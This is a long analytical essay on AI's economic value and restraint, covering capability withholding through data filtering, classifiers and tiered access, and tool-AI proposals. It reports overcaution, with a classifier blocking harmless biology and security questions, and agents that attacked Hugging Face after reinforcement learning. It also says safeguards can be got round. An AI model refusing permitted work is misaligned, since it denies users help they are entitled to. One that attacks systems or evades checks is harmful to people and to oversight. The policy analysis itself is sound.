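The first big plan was a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska. Nearby Inupiat villagers opposed it, as did some of the biologists the commission had hired to study the site, and the commission shelved the plan in 1962. That July it exploded a 104-kiloton nuclear bomb in the Nevada desert to test the method. The blast left a crater almost 400 metres wide but also spread fallout over a large area. A 1963 treaty then prohibited explosions that sent radioactive debris across a border, which made large nuclear excavations much harder to approve. In 1970 an official study of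 a new canal across Central America recommended conventional digging.

The gas tests did little better. Three nuclear explosions in New Mexico and Colorado between 1967 and 1973 released less gas than their planners had hoped, and the gas was slightly radioactive, so no utility sold it. In 1974 Colorado's voters chose to require their approval for any further nuclear explosion in the state. The programme ended in 1977, after 27 tests.

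Disappointing results were only part of the reason for giving up peaceful nuclear explosions, since the treaty and the protests would have hindered a more successful technology too. The Soviet Union, where citizens had little chance to object, set off more than 100 before it stopped in 1988. It used several to put out gas-well fires, so the technology had some practical use.

Plowshare ran for twenty years because of its expected value, but it produced almost nothing that anybody could sell. Ending it was easy because no household or factory had come to rely on it. In the terms above, *r* was close to zero all along, and *g* collapsed when *e* did.

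Peaceful nuclear explosions are a low-value technology that people gave up, but their low value became clear only after years of testing. In the 1960s governments expected so much from them that the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised countries without nuclear weapons a share of the benefits. A government that gave them up in 1957 would have believed it was giving up something important.

### How much of AI's value has arrived?

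AI has both parts of *g*, but estimates of *r* vary with the evidence used. The main sources are the developers' sales, a US Census Bureau survey of firms, a survey McKinsey published in August 2026, and a 2026 study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang.

| Evidence | Latest figure | Who reports it | Audited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sales | $81 billion a year, at November's rate | The company | No |
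| OpenAI's sales | About $50 billion a year, at November's rate | The press | No |
| American firms using AI | 22 percent, up from 18 percent eight months earlier | Census Bureau, from firms' answers | No |
| Large firms expanding their use of agents | 40 percent, up from 27 percent a year earlier | McKinsey, from firms' answers | No |
| Firms that see any effect on operating profit | 37 percent, about the same as a year earlier | McKinsey, from firms' answers | No |
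| Coding activity with AI tools | Up by as much as 180 percent | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | No, researchers' estimate |
| Software releases with AI tools | Up by 30 percent | Demirer, Musolff and Yang | No, researchers' estimate |

Anthropic will have earned much less than $81 billion over all of 2026, because its sales grew during the year. As a listed company it will have to publish audited annual accounts, which will be better evidence than anything in the table. The Census figures, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August, are also uncertain. Baily and colleagues found 17 percent for March, which fits poorly with a steady rise from 18 to 22 percent, so such counts are probably reliable only to within a few points.

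People expected value to show up first in programming. If the increases of 180 percent in activity and 30 percent in releases apply to the same programmers, each unit of activity now leads to less than half as many releases as before. Downloads have not risen to match. Perhaps people still have to test the code and decide what to build, or perhaps users don't want much more software. The study may also miss some of the benefit, because companies write a lot of code for their own use that they never release.

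Flat profits are ambiguous too. When every firm in an industry cuts its costs, competition passes much of the saving on to customers, so AI could be creating considerable social value that firms cannot keep as profit. Some of the spending will also have gone to failed experiments.

#### Large already, or mostly forecast?

One argument that AI's value is already large is that the two developers have combined sales of about $131 billion a year. Even after adjusting for inflation, that is more than fifteen times the size of the CFC market when governments restricted it. Millions of people use these products at work, and many would be angry to lose them.

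The same $131 billion is about 0.1 percent of world output. If AI adds half a percentage point to growth for ten years, which is consistent with the IMF's estimate, it will eventually be worth about $6 trillion a year, and current sales are roughly 2 percent of that. The four largest data-centre builders are spending about $600 billion on AI this year, more than four times the two developers' sales, so investors are mostly paying for future value.

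The two sides agree about the figures, but one compares AI with other products and the other compares it with what people expect it to become. Rajan gives a customer's view of the gap in Mint, noting that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts that claim to settle 377 open questions in mathematics, yet his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a problem with a transfer.

### Has the window closed?

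One view is that it is too late for restraint, because AI already has users, revenue and a large workforce. Korzekwa thought the early taboo on geoengineering worked because it kept a small research community away from one topic, and he doubted that this would work for AI because many people have already built careers in it. Berg's letter also needed to persuade only a small field. AI developers pay for their own training, so no funder can attach conditions as the NIH did.

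This argument is convincing when applied to withdrawing AI products but weaker for a pause, because the gains a pause would delay are still forecasts.

The opposite view is that restraint can become easier again when expectations fall. If the company whose *g* dropped from $50 billion to $20 billion expected harm and penalties totalling $30 billion, it would go ahead before the fall and hold back afterwards. Something like this has happened to AI before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had achieved disappointingly little, and Britain cut its funding. Work slowed for years without any ban, but picked up again when hopes returned.

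A slump may also make people less afraid, because someone who stops believing that very powerful AI is coming has less reason to fear it. The expected harm then falls together with the expected gain. If the company's expected harm and penalties drop from $30 billion to $10 billion, it will go ahead even with *g* at 20. This is another form of Collingridge's dilemma, since limits may be easiest to adopt when the fewest people think they are needed. To avoid this problem, a government could use a slump to pass a limit that applies only once models reach a certain capability. Companies that no longer expected to reach that capability would have little reason to oppose the limit. The fall in technology shares in 2026 was too small to test any of this, because it barely changed the companies' spending plans.

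A serious accident directly raises the expected harm. Korzekwa calls such events "warning shots", and notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima and opponents of challenge trials still cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. He isn't sure whether these events changed the outcome or just gave opponents a memorable argument. The reaction is also hard to control. He thinks that Chernobyl was a good argument for safer reactors, but that many people took it as an argument for having none. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face led to pauses of a few weeks and a voluntary accord, but an event on that scale was not enough to bring binding limits on training.

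Rajan sees an opportunity for restraint even without a slump or a disaster, because many American politicians want to pause approvals of new data centres. He expects that scarcer computing would force investors to put less of it into developing models, and that higher AI prices would make employers reconsider replacing staff, while regulators caught up. But developers who still expected enormous gains might use scarce chips for training first and make their customers wait.

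Signs that the easier period for restraint had ended would include customers still buying AI products after developers raised prices enough to cover their costs, and the share of firms reporting an effect on profit rising well above 37 percent. The clearest sign would be a government that restricted an AI product already in use and had to back down because voters wanted it back.

If restraint can become easier again after a technology's value is realised, we should expect AI training budgets to fall sharply after a slump, and legislators to pass binding limits then or soon after an accident. Those limits would also have to stay in force through the next boom, as Cambridge's recombinant DNA rules did after Biogen arrived.

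## Can dangerous capabilities be withheld from a model that is still sold?

A limit on AI can cover only some of a model's capabilities. People who feared a general-purpose technology usually kept it and banned certain uses, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began to do something similar. This approach suits dangers that belong to a particular subject, mainly biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. People who want help with a tax return don't need help making a nerve agent, so a company can in principle withhold that help and still sell them the model.

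### Measuring separability

Separability is the degree to which a company can withhold a dangerous capability without losing the valuable ones. To measure it, let *V* be a model's score on useful work and *D* its score on dangerous work, with 0 for the unrestricted model and 1 for the restricted one. The cost of separation is the share of useful ability lost divided by the share of dangerous ability removed:

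*c* = [(*V*₀ − *V*₁) / *V*₀] ÷ [(*D*₀ − *D*₁) / *D*₀]

If *c* is 0, the dangerous capability can be removed without harming the rest of the model, and if *c* is 1, the company might as well sell a weaker model. Revenue would measure this better than test scores, but nobody can observe what the same model would have earned without its safeguards.

Anthropic sells one model in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.1, but Claude Mythos 5.1 is for vetted users and has looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Mythos scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 engineering and science tasks, and Fable scored 55.8 percent. By this rough measure, Fable performed 8.4 percent worse than Mythos, presumably because its safeguards interrupted some tasks.

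Anthropic says that Fable is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, an older model. In a test of turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, Mythos succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, and Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, succeeded in 131. If Opus 4.8 does no better than Opus 5, the safeguards remove at least 47 percent of this ability, and *c* is at most 0.084 / 0.47, or about 0.18. The Terminal-Bench gap is only about twice its margin of error, so the true loss of useful ability could be close to zero or twice as large as measured. The gap also probably overstates the loss for office work, because many of the tasks involve biology, chemistry or low-level programming.

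### Leaving hazardous text out of the training data

A model that has never read about a subject knows little about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether developers can use this to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They filtered the training data as follows:

1. A language model read 24,453 documents on hazardous biology and listed their key terms.
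2. A program searched every training document for those terms. About 92 percent contained fewer than two and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and marked the ones to remove.

For most of the data, the researchers skipped the third step and dropped every document the search had flagged, about 8 percent of the total. They then trained several models from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on the full set.

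Filtering the training data took less than 1 percent as much computing as training did. On questions about weapons-related biology that did not list possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense did not measurably drop. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining meant to restore the dangerous knowledge as models with safeguards added after training, which matters for models that anyone can download and retrain.

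The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts. The lack of side effects was found only for abilities outside biology, so a drug company can learn little from it about what it would lose. The method looks less promising for hacking, because much of the text that explains how to attack software also explains how software works, which a coding assistant needs to know.

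A filtered model can still use facts that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could therefore restore the missing knowledge for trusted users by connecting the model to a restricted database when they log in.

### Screening requests and answers

A company can also leave the model as it is and check what goes in and out. It uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and forbidden. Anthropic's system for hacking requests works in stages:

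1. Staff collect examples of forbidden conversations, add variations that imitate attempts to get round the safeguards, and train the classifiers on them.
2. A cheap detector reads the main model's internal activity in every conversation and passes on anything that looks related to hacking.
3. A separate language model reads those conversations and, together with the detector's result, determines whether to block them.
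4. In most products, an older and weaker model then answers the blocked request.

Screening now takes much less computing than it first did. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes Anthropic's first published version, reports that screening added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and led to refusals of an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports refusals of 0.05 percent. Its system uses one-fortieth as much computing as an intermediate design, which used about 50 percent more than the original kind. If those ratios apply to the original figure, screening now adds roughly 0.9 percent (23.7 × 1.5 / 40).

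Both papers tested classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The refusal rate depends heavily on how broadly a company defines what is forbidden. For Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a large "safety margin", which also blocked harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's figure, reported by Tech Jack Solutions, fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions switched to the weaker model. That could be up to a hundred times the newest published refusal rate, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because a session usually contains many requests.

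None of these safeguards is perfect, and skilled people with enough time can sometimes defeat them.

### Selling the full model to vetted users

Tiered access gives different customers different versions of a model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes three levels for security work. The public gets a general model with screening. Approved defenders get Daybreak Blue, which is the same model without the outer screening. A smaller group, Daybreak Red, gets a model that OpenAI trained for security research and taught to refuse less. Applicants prove their identity, accept monitoring and sign legal statements about how they will use the model. Since September, individual members have also needed a physical security key to log in.

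OpenAI measured how often each version carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of attacks or getting past a login.

| Version | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier model for Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer screening made almost no difference to these requests, because OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse them. The test is OpenAI's own and covers only advanced work, so it doesn't show how often the public model refuses ordinary security tasks.

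Vetting takes time and excludes some customers. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), so a European drug company could not buy it however trustworthy it was. Anthropic also sells what the model produces without selling access to the model. Any customer with an enterprise subscription can use its Claude Security service, in which Mythos 5.1 searches the customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs.

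### What customers lost in 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8 instead. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article from deeplearning.ai, called these limits on users unprecedented.

Security researchers were among the first to complain. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post, according to The Context's *Fable's Guardrails Are Blocking the Security Researchers Who Want to Use It* (2026). The website seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, and the safeguards blocked 43. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.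 The sample is small, and its author chose subjects that would show the problem, but the results suggest that the first classifier reacted more to the topic of biology than to danger.

Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. An update in August reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85 percent. People could again ask about their symptoms or lab results, but Anthropic said that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

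The September version, Fable 5.1, lets customers look for flaws in source code, the code programmers write, but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form users receive. It interrupts defensive coding less often than Fable 5 did, but more often than Opus 5, which has weaker hacking skills and a narrower safety margin.

OpenAI also withheld some capabilities from the public when it released GPT-6 Astra. The public version reviews and repairs code but refuses to write an attack demonstrating a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced features. These testers include the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, an OpenAI spokesperson told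 Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to admit Daybreak Blue members next. Customers resented the slow release, and Sam Altman apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

Both companies' revenue was higher in November than in the summer, although it might have grown faster without the restrictions. A company can also charge for capabilities it withholds from the public, and Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales of defensive security as a critical source of revenue.

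### Attack and defence need the same skills

An obvious objection to separating out cyber capabilities is that someone who defends a network has to think like an intruder. Anthropic accepts that all security skills can serve both sides, and sorts requests to Fable by how much they offer attackers compared with defenders:

- Prohibited: ransomware, spyware, and sabotage of power or water systems. The classifiers aim to block all of these.
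- High-risk dual use: breaking into systems to test them, and writing attacks on known flaws. Professionals do this every day, but the classifiers block it for now.
- Low-risk dual use: scanning public systems, and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction.
- Benign: writing secure code, installing repairs and investigating break-ins.

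Whether high-risk work is a service or a crime depends on whether the system's owner agreed to it, and a classifier cannot determine that from the request. Tiered access deals with this by checking the customer.

The benchmark scores suggest that the skills are easier to separate than the objection implies. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model looks for unknown flaws in widely used free software and then tries to exploit them. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7 percent of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4 percent, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program 17 times, against 4 for Opus 5. The newer model's advantage on this test was almost entirely in exploiting flaws, the skill attackers need most, so a customer who only wants to find and repair flaws would lose little by using the weaker model.

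Some defenders need a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious. The technology chief of the security company SpecterOps said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not solved after weeks of occasional effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its own announcement, but it shows what kind of customer loses by being outside the programme.

### Medicine and weapons need the same science

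Dangerous knowledge may be harder to separate from useful knowledge in biology. Scientists grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. Anthropic gives both examples to explain why harmful and helpful requests can look alike.

The August update is evidence that much of the early loss came from a crude classifier, because Anthropic removed most of the interruptions while, by its own tests, still generally catching dangerous requests. The remaining loss, in virology, toxicology and molecular design, comes from real overlap between legitimate and dangerous work, so a more precise classifier will probably recover less of it.

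When Fable blocks such a request, the biologist gets Opus 5 instead, which has its own, looser safeguards. The table shows the percentage scores of Opus 5 and the unrestricted Mythos 5.1 on tests of useful laboratory science.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 69.2 | 65.7 |
| Designing new proteins | 46.0 | 42.4 |
| Predicting the effect of mutations | 49.3 | 47.7 |
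| Finding errors in lab instructions | 70.2 | 61.1 |
| Extending lab instructions | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| Data problems that human experts did not solve | 44.1 | 51.8 |

Opus 5 scores 13 percent lower than Mythos on one of these tests and 17 percent higher on another, so an ordinary researcher seems to lose fairly little by using it instead. But if Opus 5 is nearly as good at useful biology, it may also be nearly as good at dangerous biology, in which case the safeguards remove little of the dangerous ability. Anthropic says that Opus 5 has less biological ability and could not help a malicious user as much, but these tests do not measure that kind of help.

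Vetting may work better for biology than for hacking, because most drug companies and universities are easy to identify. Anthropic has started a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to versions of its models with looser biology safeguards.

### Open-weight models follow within months

A company can keep a dangerous capability from the public only until someone else releases a model that has it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. In 2026, British government tests of hacking ability found a lag of about seven months. On these figures, withholding a capability from a closed model delays its spread by a year or less.

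How much the delay helps depends on the capability. Software owners can use the time to fix flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system and is working with others to repair them. If a flaw is repaired before free models can exploit it, only machines whose owners don't install the update remain exposed. Nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in seven months, so a delay helps against biological weapons only if governments use it to prepare vaccines, tests and checks on who buys dangerous materials.

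Anthropic also limits distillation, which means training another model on a stronger model's answers. Fable 5 sent some distillation requests to the weaker model. If developers who are behind catch up partly through distillation, blocking it would keep them behind for longer as well as protect Anthropic's business.

The lag also limits what the company gives up, because customers lose each capability only temporarily. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so what it blocks changes as those models improve. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could have found it that month would have been very dangerous, but finding it today adds nothing because every security scanner already detects it.

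Filtering training data is the only method here that could protect an open-weight model after its release, but only if the developers of those models use it. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers have mentioned filtering their data but have not said exactly what they removed or how well it worked.

### How much revenue depends on what is withheld?

The figures above allow a rough estimate of what the two largest developers give up. Let *f* be the share of sessions that the safeguards interrupt, *w* how much an interrupted customer spends compared with the average, and *k* the share of the work's value that the customer loses by getting a weaker model. Some customers never sign up because they know the model will refuse them, so *n* scales the loss up to include them. As a share of current sales, the revenue that depends on the withheld capabilities is

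*f* × *w* × *k* × *n*

The estimates of *f* start from Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The high case uses 5 percent. The middle case assumes that half of the interruptions were about biology and that only those fell by 85 percent, which leaves about 3 percent. The low case assumes that all interruptions fell by 85 percent and rounds up to 1 percent. The other values are guesses. The last row applies the result to the two developers' combined sales of about $131 billion a year, which assumes that OpenAI's customers resemble Anthropic's.

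| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, sessions interrupted | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| *w*, spending compared with the average | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| *k*, value lost with a weaker model | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| *n*, adjustment for customers who stay away | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Share of revenue | 0.25% | 3.4% | 15% |
| Revenue a year | $0.3 billion | $4.4 billion | $20 billion |

The actual loss is smaller, because vetted customers pay for the full versions. If tiered access recovers half of the middle figure, the developers forgo about $2.2 billion a year, or 1.7 percent of their sales. If a company expects a serious attack using its model to cost it more than that in lawsuits, lost customers or new laws, it has a commercial reason to withhold the capability, even if its rivals do not.

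The most uncertain value is *n*, since nobody can count the drug companies that never became customers. *n* may also grow. Anthropic believes that AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, where its safeguards still block the most professional work. Suppose a fifth of AI's eventual revenue would come from that field, and half of that revenue depended on capabilities blocked in the public version. Withholding them would then put 10 percent of revenue at risk, three times the middle estimate, and developers would face much more pressure to approve customers quickly or block less.

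## What if the danger lies in the same general abilities that make AI valuable?

Refusing requests about weapons or hacking probably costs a developer only a few percent of its sales. Many people are more afraid of AI systems that work for long periods without supervision, are good at almost any mental task, or can do AI research themselves. Giving up these abilities would cost far more, because customers pay for broad competence and for agents that finish a job unaided, and AI companies expect automated research to improve everything they sell.

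### Proposals that keep most of the value

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, names three properties of AI systems: autonomy (acting without direction), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He would bar any system that combines all three at the level of top human experts, and allow systems that lack at least one. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A program that answers expert questions on any subject is general and intelligent but takes no action. A personal assistant would be allowed to act on its own in many areas if it weren't very capable.

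Two caps on computing would support this. Nobody could use more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model or more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. By March 2025, no developer had reached the training cap. By Aguirre's rough estimate, OpenAI's o3 model needed about 10²⁰ operations a second to solve certain puzzles as fast as a person, so the cap on running a model would limit a system like o3 to reasoning at roughly human speed. Aguirre expects both caps to become harder to maintain as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Developers of systems with all three properties would also have to pay for any harm the systems caused, even if nobody could prove negligence.

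Aguirre thinks the world would "lose surprisingly little". He notes that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about one hundred-thousandth of the computing that GPT-4 did. Biologists with better tools could speed up medicine without a data centre full of artificial biologists. He also cites economic models in which automation raises wages until machines can replace workers entirely, when wages collapse. Stopping before that point would keep the higher productivity and protect pay. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost". These are reasons to expect a modest loss, but they don't establish its size.

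Aguirre also concedes that greatly increasing one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that people could probably make a very general and capable system autonomous. Today's coding agents already come close to combining all three, since they run on general models, write professional code and can work for hours unaided.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler describes a future in which the world would give up only the single agent that pursues open-ended goals. He pictures advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited resources. Translation is his example of a safe service that might far exceed human ability. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost every task. Drexler argues that agents with open-ended goals "offer no compelling value" because customers want services, which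 the collection already provides.

Drexler's claim about value depends on whether splitting work into services makes it slower or worse. Developers have since found it convenient to train one general model and give it many jobs, so the limits would now have to apply to each job. For example, a company could give an agent one task, a budget and a deadline. But Drexler's proposal still lets AI do AI research, which he expects to speed up AI development more and more, so it offers little to people who fear that acceleration. He also accepts that the services could help people build dangerous agents.

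Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, wants to build a system that explains the world without acting in it. His nonprofit, LawZero, began in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call the system a Scientist AI. One part of it generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It would keep no memory from one question to the next. Scientists could use it like this:

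1. The system works out how likely each of several theories is, given the existing data.
2. It suggests experiments that would help tell the theories apart.
3. People run the experiments.
4. The results join the data, and the cycle repeats.

A Scientist AI could also guard an ordinary agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking it if the probability is too high. On its own, though, it wouldn't book a trip or install software. Bengio and colleagues base their claim about value on science, where programs such as AlphaFold have made discoveries easier without being agents. They also hope that countries will agree on limits more readily if they can get many of AI's benefits safely. But they admit that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and telling it the result each time.

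A later design deliberately restores some agency. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which ordinary program code, which people can inspect, determines when to consult the predictor and what to do with its answers. The predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and its training never rewards it for what happens after it answers. The researchers prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm by systematically understating risks.

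LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents a formal safety case for an AI predictor. The proof leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, and the stage of the design that separates what someone claimed from what is true is so far only a list of requirements. The proof covers the predictor but not every agent that people might build around it. Adding agency could recover much of the commercial value, but the commercially valuable agent would then have a weaker safety guarantee than the predictor.

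The three proposals treat the feared abilities differently.

| Proposal | Long unsupervised work | Broad competence | AI research by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Yes, if the system is narrow or weaker | Yes, if the system is passive or weaker | Tools for human researchers, within the caps on computing |
| Drexler | Only as a series of limited tasks | Yes, across many services | Yes |
| Scientist AI, 2025 version | No | Yes | Advice to human researchers |

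### Why tools tend to become agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, doubts that people will settle for tools. Drivers don't want good directions so much as to arrive without driving. Keeping a person in the process also costs more as AI gets faster. Let *h* be the share of a job's time that a person spends checking, and suppose AI does the rest *k* times as fast as before. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

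1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If checking takes up 10 percent of the time a job takes and AI does the rest twice as fast, the job goes 1.8 times as fast with the checker and 2.2 times as fast without. If AI is 100 times as fast, the job goes 9 times as fast with the checker and 111 times as fast without. Firms that removed the checker would then have a large advantage, working about 12 times as fast as firms that kept it.

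People may also stop being useful for checking an AI's work. Gwern describes chess tournaments in which people teamed up with computers. At first people chose most of the moves, and later they picked from the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes were deciding more and more games.

Gwern also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose what data to study, how long to think and which software to use can learn more from the same amount of computing. In principle, an agent that has learned when to do nothing should never do worse than a tool, but OpenAI's agents had not learned this when they attacked Hugging Face. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from predicting fixed text, so a tool might know nearly as much as an agent even if it gets less done. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic kept using reinforcement learning after blaming it for part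 of their agents' misbehaviour, presumably because it makes their products better. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, AI companies are making their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change. Suppose checking an agent's work costs $50 a task, and an unchecked agent does $100,000 of damage to the company once in every 1,000 tasks. The damage averages $100 a task, so the company keeps the checker. If the agent improves to one accident in 10,000 tasks, the average falls to $10 and the company drops the checker. But if each accident also does $5 million of damage to other people, and the law makes the company pay for it, the average is $510 and the checker stays. The liability that Aguirre proposes would therefore counter much of the economic pressure, at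 least for accidents small enough for a company to pay for.

#### How much do agents earn?

In February 2026 Anthropic said that its coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, about 18 percent of the company's $14 billion total. That share leaves out customers who use Claude through other companies' coding tools. Anthropic's sales have grown almost sixfold since then. OpenAI probably gets a smaller share from agents, because so many of its customers pay for a chatbot.

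If agents bring in between 18 and 70 percent of Anthropic's revenue and between 5 and 30 percent of OpenAI's, they would account for $17–72 billion of the two companies' combined $131 billion a year. Only the 18 percent is based on a company's figures, and the other shares are guesses. Even the low end is about four times the $4.4 billion that seems to depend on the hacking and biology skills that developers withhold. A rule against full autonomy wouldn't eliminate all of this revenue, because companies could still sell agents that ask for approval before important steps.

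#### Tools and agents over twenty years

In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares two hypothetical American economies from 2025 to 2045. In one, AI only makes people more productive, while in the other it can fully replace workers and researchers and copy itself. The results come from 1,000 simulations with different assumptions.

| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
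|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tools only | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agents | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average across the simulations, the economy with agents is 3.6 times as large by 2045 as the one with tools. A few simulations with explosive growth raise that average a lot. At median growth rates, the economy with agents would be only about 65 percent larger.

The gap also depends on how Sytsma defines the two economies. In the economy with only tools, the number of people limits research, while in the other, agents can multiply. He assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want. Most of today's products, including coding agents that people supervise, would count as tools in this model, so the result is little help in estimating the cost of banning them. It suggests that the large gains come from AI that can fully replace people.

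Sytsma calculated that the safety of a tools-only economy would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's output to make up for the growth lost until 2045. The figure is lower for societies that dislike risk more, because the gains from agents are so uncertain. With a life valued at $10 million, as before, giving up such agents would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of everyone dying by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. If the difference in growth lasted beyond 2045, the reduction would have to be about 2 to 7 points.

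This threshold is much higher than the 0.04 points that would justify a cheap one-year pause. But Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many AI researchers put the risk of a catastrophe from superintelligence above 10 percent. Someone who believed those estimates could reasonably choose tools if doing so removed a large part of the risk.

### Limiting how capable models may be

A capability cap avoids having to decide what counts as autonomous. Its cost depends on how much more the newest models are worth than older ones. Let *q* be the value that each year's models add, as a fraction of the value of the previous year's. After *n* years, a cap leaves users with this share of the value they would otherwise have had:

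1 / (1 + *q*)ⁿ

If *q*, the premium for the newest model, is 5 percent, users lose about 5 percent of the value after one year and 39 percent after ten. If *q* is 50 percent, they lose a third after one year and 98 percent after ten. A cap therefore takes little value from users in its first few years only if the premium is small.

Developers publish little about revenue by model. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, reported in 2025 that about 45 percent of Anthropic's users were using Claude 4 models within a month of their release. This suggests that customers prefer new models, but it doesn't show how much more they would pay for them, because the main Claude 4 model cost the same as the one it replaced.

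Prices are a better clue to how much customers value the newest models. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test fell 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, a job that cost $50 with the best model one year might cost about $1 the next. Someone who still pays $50 for the newest model must think the improvement is worth at least $49, and many customers do buy the newest models. But much of the market may be people who barely notice the price, since an office worker's AI subscription costs little compared with a salary.

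Revenue can also exaggerate the value of the newest model. Suppose an old model saves a customer $10 on a task and a new one saves $12. Several companies offer the old model's abilities, so competition has pushed its price down to $1. The developer of the new model can charge up to $3, since the customer is then $9 better off either way. At that price, the new model brings in three times the revenue per task but creates only 20 percent more value.

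In this example, customers would lose little if a cap kept every developer at the old level, because the extra $2 had gone into the new model's price. The leading developer would lose two-thirds of its revenue. It would save the cost of training stronger models, but it would become much less profitable as free models caught up. Leading AI companies therefore have reason to oppose a cap much more strongly than its cost to society would justify.

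The premium is probably highest for agents, because they have to get many steps right. A model that succeeds at 99 percent of steps completes a 100-step job 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 99.9 percent, it completes the job 90 percent of the time. The same improvement hardly matters for drafting an email. A cap would therefore sacrifice little value on simple tasks but a lot on long ones that current agents cannot finish reliably.

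The premium may be small because people have barely used what existing models can do. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought GPT-4-generation models, with further fine-tuning, were enough for "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". Few workers use AI daily, and most firms still see no effect on profits.

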